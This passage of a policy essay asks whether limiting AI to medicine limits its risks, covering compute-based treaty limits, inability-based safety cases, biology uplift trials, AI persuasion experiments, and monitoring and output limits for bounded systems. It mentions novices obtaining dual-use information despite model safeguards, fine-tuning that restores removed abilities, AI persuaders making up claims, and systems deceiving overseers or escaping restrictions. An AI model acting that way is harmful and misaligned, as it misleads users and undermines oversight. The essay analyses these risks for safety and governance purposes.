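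Scher and colleagues' definition of superintelligence covers any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It doesn't mention breadth, so in principle it could include a specialist. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, so they base the limits on compute instead of testing for this ability.

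Specialised systems would get two kinds of exemption. Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. An international technical body could also authorise larger training runs for activities its director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The United States and China would each have a veto.

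| Medical project | European Commission | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator around an existing general model | The model inside remains general-purpose | Allowed, because prompting changes no weights |
| Fine-tuning a general model on clinical records | New duties presumed above a third of the original compute | Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^23 for models that predate the treaty |
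| New general base for medicine | General-purpose duties, with more above 10^25 FLOP | Banned above 10^24 FLOP without an exemption |
| Language model trained only on medicine | Presumed general above 10^23 FLOP, but the provider can contest it | The same compute limits, with an exemption possible |

The post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP is high enough that, unless the inspectors objected, a hospital could adapt the model thoroughly and someone else could restore an ability. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. The cap would therefore allow fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on about 17 billion tokens, more than 50 times the text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they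 would need about 73 days to reach the cap.

MAI-DxO could keep operating as it is, but improving it would be harder. Its accuracy has risen mostly because the general models underneath it have improved, and the treaty restricts research that improves those models. A laboratory that relied on such research to improve diagnosis would have trouble showing that its work advances only medicine. This would be easier to show for a laboratory that worked on clinical data or on better ways to order tests.

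The approval process would also let inspectors examine how a model was trained, which output tests cannot do. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over the training code, give supervised access to all the training data, and provide copies of the model on request during training. An inspector who knows that a model was trained only on medical text has good reason to expect it to be bad at hacking, before running any tests. This evidence works best for a specialist model trained from scratch, because the records for a medical model built on a general base would show training data on nearly every subject.

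Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that their numbers are guesses. Their draft still shows a problem that any stricter regime would face. A medical exemption depends on how reliably a medical model can be told from a general one, and they leave that judgement to officials.

### An inability argument for a medical system

Engineers in safety-critical industries write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. The operator updates the document from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

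An AI developer could build a safety case on what its model cannot do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. Such an argument mainly requires justifying the capability thresholds and showing that the evaluations are valid, meaning that they measure the intended abilities and that their results hold outside the test. The paper expects early safety cases for general models to rely on inability, and later ones to need a different argument because the models will eventually cross the thresholds. A specialist model with a real ability limit would be an exception, because it could become superhuman in its field and still be covered by the simpler inability argument.

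*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a safety case about hacking could be structured. The developer identifies ways an attacker could use the system to do harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim.

For the chest-pain assistant, the main claim might be that a skilled team with the weights, ordinary tools and $1 million for further training could not make it write malicious software better than the best free model does. The $1 million is an invented figure, but the developer would have to name a budget and defend both that amount and the choice of the free model as the comparison. A smaller budget may be reasonable if the weights stay on a well-guarded server, but probably not if hospitals receive copies.

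The developer then needs evidence for each part. It has to show that its test tasks cover the ways of doing harm that worry security experts, and report the number of runs, the successes and the resulting bound. It should describe what the elicitation team tried, and whether the same team could bring out the skill in the base model. It should also include the retraining curve, with the recipe that took the fewest resources and the level at which the score flattened out. A record of the training data should be included too, because it would help explain why the model lacks the skill. If the developer cannot explain this, its case depends entirely on the tests.

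All of this would have to be repeated for weapons, manipulation and anything else on the list. Suppose the safety case depends on five claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The case can therefore be weak overall even if each claim looks solid, which is a good reason to have outsiders challenge the weakest claim.

Microsoft could not make an inability argument about programming for MAI-DxO, because the underlying model, GPT-5, programs well. It would have to argue instead that the software around the model prevents misuse, which is an argument about a use limit. An inability argument might work better for the Mayo Clinic model, depending on how Microsoft trains it.

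Even a sound case for a domain limit would need partial rechecking after each new search tool, round of fine-tuning on local records or better way of prompting. King and Nori count the ability to swap the underlying model as a strength of MAI-DxO, but each swap would mean repeating all the tests.

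## Whether a limit to medicine would limit the risk

Suppose a medical system treats patients better than any doctor does, and outside testers have confirmed that it is poor at everything else. The testers would still want to know whether it could help someone make a weapon or manipulate people. The limit to medicine offers less protection against these risks, because full medical competence includes much of the knowledge and skill that both require.

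### What full medical competence includes

Suleyman expects "highly capable planning and prediction in operational clinical settings" and wants world-class treatment to be available everywhere. A system that could do this would know how microbes infect people and resist drugs, and how much of a toxin is fatal. It would understand people well enough to get an embarrassed patient to talk and a reluctant one to take the tablets. It would be good at designing experiments, because medicine advances through trials and hospital laboratories often have to work out why a test has failed. It would also plan over months or years, for instance by adjusting a diabetic's care as other illnesses appear.

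Knowledge of pathogens and skill at persuasion can cause harm directly, but experimental design and planning are mostly harmless unless combined with something else. For example, skill at experimental design could help a person trying to make a toxin work out why an experiment failed, and a system with aims of its own could pursue them for longer if it planned well.

Few medical jobs require all of these abilities. A system that reads X-rays does not need to persuade anyone, and a family doctor must recognise and treat anthrax but never has to grow it. A developer could therefore define its domain as clinical care and leave out laboratory virology. Filtering experiments suggest this is possible, at least in small models. Vaccine researchers would then need a different system.

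### Novices in the laboratory

The danger of a model's medical knowledge depends partly on whether the model can help people do things they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had the use of a well-equipped laboratory. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The tasks were modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

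Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks. AI seemed to help more with the early stages. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

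That range runs from slight harm to more than doubling a novice's chances. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence that it did not turn these novices into competent virologists. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

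Part of the problem was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many had also requested wrong pieces. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%.

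This probably overstates how easy the hands-on work was, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial using these models.

AI helps novices much more with biology they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with 10 people in one group and 47 in the other. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite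 the models' safeguards.

One of the tests covers practical troubleshooting in virology. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently got much less help from the models than was available.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic skills. They work at SecureBio, which focuses on such risks, and this may influence their view. But the trial results give it some support, since many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher.

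All of these studies used general models, so they don't measure how much a model limited to medicine could help a novice. But a medical model that was superhuman at infectious disease would still have much of the same biological knowledge, so its developer would need the same refusals, classifiers and customer checks as the developer of a general model. Only a narrower limit, such as to reading scans or managing heart disease, would remove that need.

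### A narrow model that designs viruses

Some models that are narrow by construction still have dual-use applications in biology. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on DNA to design new viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some of the new viruses reproduced faster than the natural virus the researchers based them on.

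These viruses cannot infect people, and doctors may one day use similar ones against bacterial infections that resist other treatment. But the experiment shows that a model unable to hold a conversation or write a program can still have a skill that would be alarming if applied to human viruses. The skill mainly extends what experts can do, since a novice would struggle to make and test hundreds of designs.

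Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a relatively lightweight model, fine-tuned on detailed biological data, can design new viruses of this kind, or toxins. A regulator that sorted models by training compute could therefore miss the specialised models that most deserve attention. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, is to work with Google DeepMind on access to DeepMind's specialised science models as well as Gemini.

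### Persuasion at the bedside

Persuading people is part of a doctor's job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 7,000 members of the public, that compared general AI models with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

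In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The professionals increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

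A medical assistant would use this ability in its ordinary work, because it is supposed to supply facts quickly to people who can't easily check them. If a drug company tuned the assistant to favour its product, or if training left it with a bias towards some treatment, patients would have trouble noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test medical conversations or persuaders whom participants already knew. They mention doctors writing to patients as an example of the kind of existing relationship that can make messages unusually effective.

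The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. This fading is less reassuring in medicine, where an assistant may talk to the same patient every week and the patient may have to decide whether to refuse surgery before the effect wears off.

Limiting a model to medicine would reduce this hazard somewhat. A model that knew only medicine could not produce 37 claims about immigration, so it would probably be bad at political campaigning. The experiment also suggests that a developer could make a model less persuasive by capping the length and speed of its replies, and these caps would work as well on a general model as on a medical one.

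### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Misuse by people is only part of what worries Suleyman. Scher and colleagues distinguish the risks of increasingly capable tools, including new biological weapons, from the risk of systems that "don't remain passive tools" and could permanently disempower humanity. They think humanity could probably survive the first kind of risk. Suleyman's promise of virtually no existential risk mostly concerns the second, so it might still hold even if a specialist system posed serious hazards.

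Whether limiting an AI to medicine would limit the risk depends on more than the system's breadth. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) attributes the danger to a combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A chess program has only intelligence, and a small language model has only generality. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best humans.

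*Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives in Keep the Future Human, recommends building "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. It says that systems with two of these properties are more useful but riskier, and that managing them will take major effort. The chapter compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger, so even the recommended kind of system can cause serious harm.

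The table applies these properties to four systems. The ratings are rough judgements, not Aguirre's.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads mammograms | Low | Low | High at one task |
| MAI-DxO advising a doctor | Low | Limited in use, high in the underlying model | High |
| Medical system that manages patients for months without a doctor | High | Moderate | High |
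| General model that only answers questions | Low | High | High |

A medical superintelligence would be highly intelligent by definition. It would also be moderately general, even if its abilities were really limited to medicine, because it has to understand people, science and how a clinic runs. Its autonomy therefore matters most. Suleyman wants to restrict autonomy, but this conflicts with his aim of world-class treatment everywhere, which presumably includes places with no doctor to approve each decision. A village clinic with one nurse, for example, would gain most from a system that acts by itself.

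Autonomy would also tend to widen the domain. A system that runs a patient's care must book appointments, chase missing results and argue with insurers, and much of that is ordinary office work. By Aguirre's account, a general model that only answers questions could be easier to manage than a medical system that acts alone. Limiting abilities would still help in one respect, since a system that cannot hack would be less able to escape its restrictions.

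### Bounded services and science without people

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made an earlier case for bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general superintelligence could. No part of it would need long-term goals of its own, and people would choose which tasks to run.

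This supports Suleyman's view that useful AI need not be one unlimited machine. But Drexler relied on limited tasks to make AI safe, and he did not think the knowledge behind them had to be narrow. His example was translation, a limited task that requires broad knowledge of the world. In his scheme, a general model could safely diagnose chest pain if it did only that and then stopped.

Drexler's collection faces the same objection as Microsoft's series of specialists, that whoever directs all the parts has a general system. *Keep the Future Human* accepts a highly general and highly capable composite of bounded components, provided that people can monitor how the parts work together. An orchestrator that let the parts run for weeks without anyone checking would give the composite the autonomy it otherwise lacks, even if every part had passed a test of narrowness.

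Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described a proposal he called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The aim is to keep the system from modelling people, because without a detailed understanding of human behaviour it should be much worse at deceiving its overseers or manipulating anyone. Hubinger acknowledged that it could not do many of the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

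Medicine as a whole fails Hubinger's condition because a doctor must work out what a patient is hiding, as Microsoft's system did when it asked someone in alcohol withdrawal about hand sanitiser. Some pieces of medicine would pass, such as predicting protein structures or designing drug molecules. The models that designed new viruses would pass too, so the condition protects against manipulation but not against dangerous biology. Limiting a system to bedside care has roughly the opposite effect, because the system can leave out most of the laboratory science but has to understand people. Reading scans is one of the few medical tasks that avoid both hazards, but it is a long way from medical superintelligence.

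### Whether competition would widen the tools

A developer might keep a system narrow one year and broaden it the next because its rivals have broadened theirs. Suleyman admits that his plans involve trade-offs under "immense competitive pressure". According to Aguirre, companies pursue general systems because automating human labour could win them a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. Even a very good medical tool has a much smaller market.

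Performance adds to this pressure. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise, because they don't have to wait for a person and can choose what to learn from. His argument concerns autonomy more than breadth, but general models also beat specialised medical products in several of the comparisons described earlier, so a hospital that chose by test scores would often buy the general one.

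Regulation and liability discourage companies from broadening medical AI. Regulators generally approve a medical device for a stated use, so a company that adds functions may need further approval, and a hospital has to know who is liable when something goes wrong. AI systems that read mammograms, for example, have not become chatbots. The claim that competition broadens narrow tools rests mostly on an argument about incentives and the recent history of language models, and it is stronger for consumer products than for regulated ones.

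Even a company that resists the pressure does little to reduce the risk from other developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A single firm that built only specialist systems would slow its rivals even less. Microsoft could still weaken one argument for racing. Developers often promise that general superintelligence will cure diseases, and if narrower tools delivered many of those cures, patients would have less reason to accept the risk. *Keep the Future Human* makes this case but acknowledges that some cures would take longer to arrive.

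### What fewer tasks and fewer permissions achieve

Suleyman's modest claim that specialised systems pose "less severe" problems of control has a better defence than the one he offers, and it works even if the underlying model stays general.

A system with few tasks is easier to monitor. If a diagnostic assistant tries to open a network connection or asks for a programming tool, a simple rule can stop it and alert someone, because its job requires neither. A general agent does these things routinely, so its monitors have to judge whether each action is legitimate.

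Fewer permissions also restrict what the system can communicate. Suppose a hospital's software accepts only a ranked list of five diseases from a fixed list of 10,000. There are about 10^20 possible answers, so each carries at most

log₂(10^20) ≈ 66 bits

of information. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit per letter, so a 294-word reply like those in the persuasion experiments carries roughly 1,500 bits. Nobody could fit a sustained argument or a set of laboratory instructions into a list of five diseases, even if the model behind it could write both. It could still harm a patient by naming the wrong disease, but a doctor can check for that.

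Clear tests also help. Testers can compare diagnoses with biopsies and later outcomes, and a hospital can decide in advance what error rate would make it withdraw the product. Keep the Future Human calls for a numerical guarantee on any autonomous action, which is far more practical for a bounded job. An insulin pump, for example, can have a separate circuit that caps the dose regardless of the controlling software's output. If the product fails, the hospital can switch it off and go back to its doctors, as long as it still employs enough of them.

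Limiting a system to medicine mainly makes these protections easier to justify, since a hospital loses little when its diagnostic tool cannot browse the internet freely. The protections weaken whenever the developer makes the product more useful. A system that questions patients can again persuade people in conversation, and one that orders tests and starts treatment has some of the autonomy that Suleyman said he would restrict.
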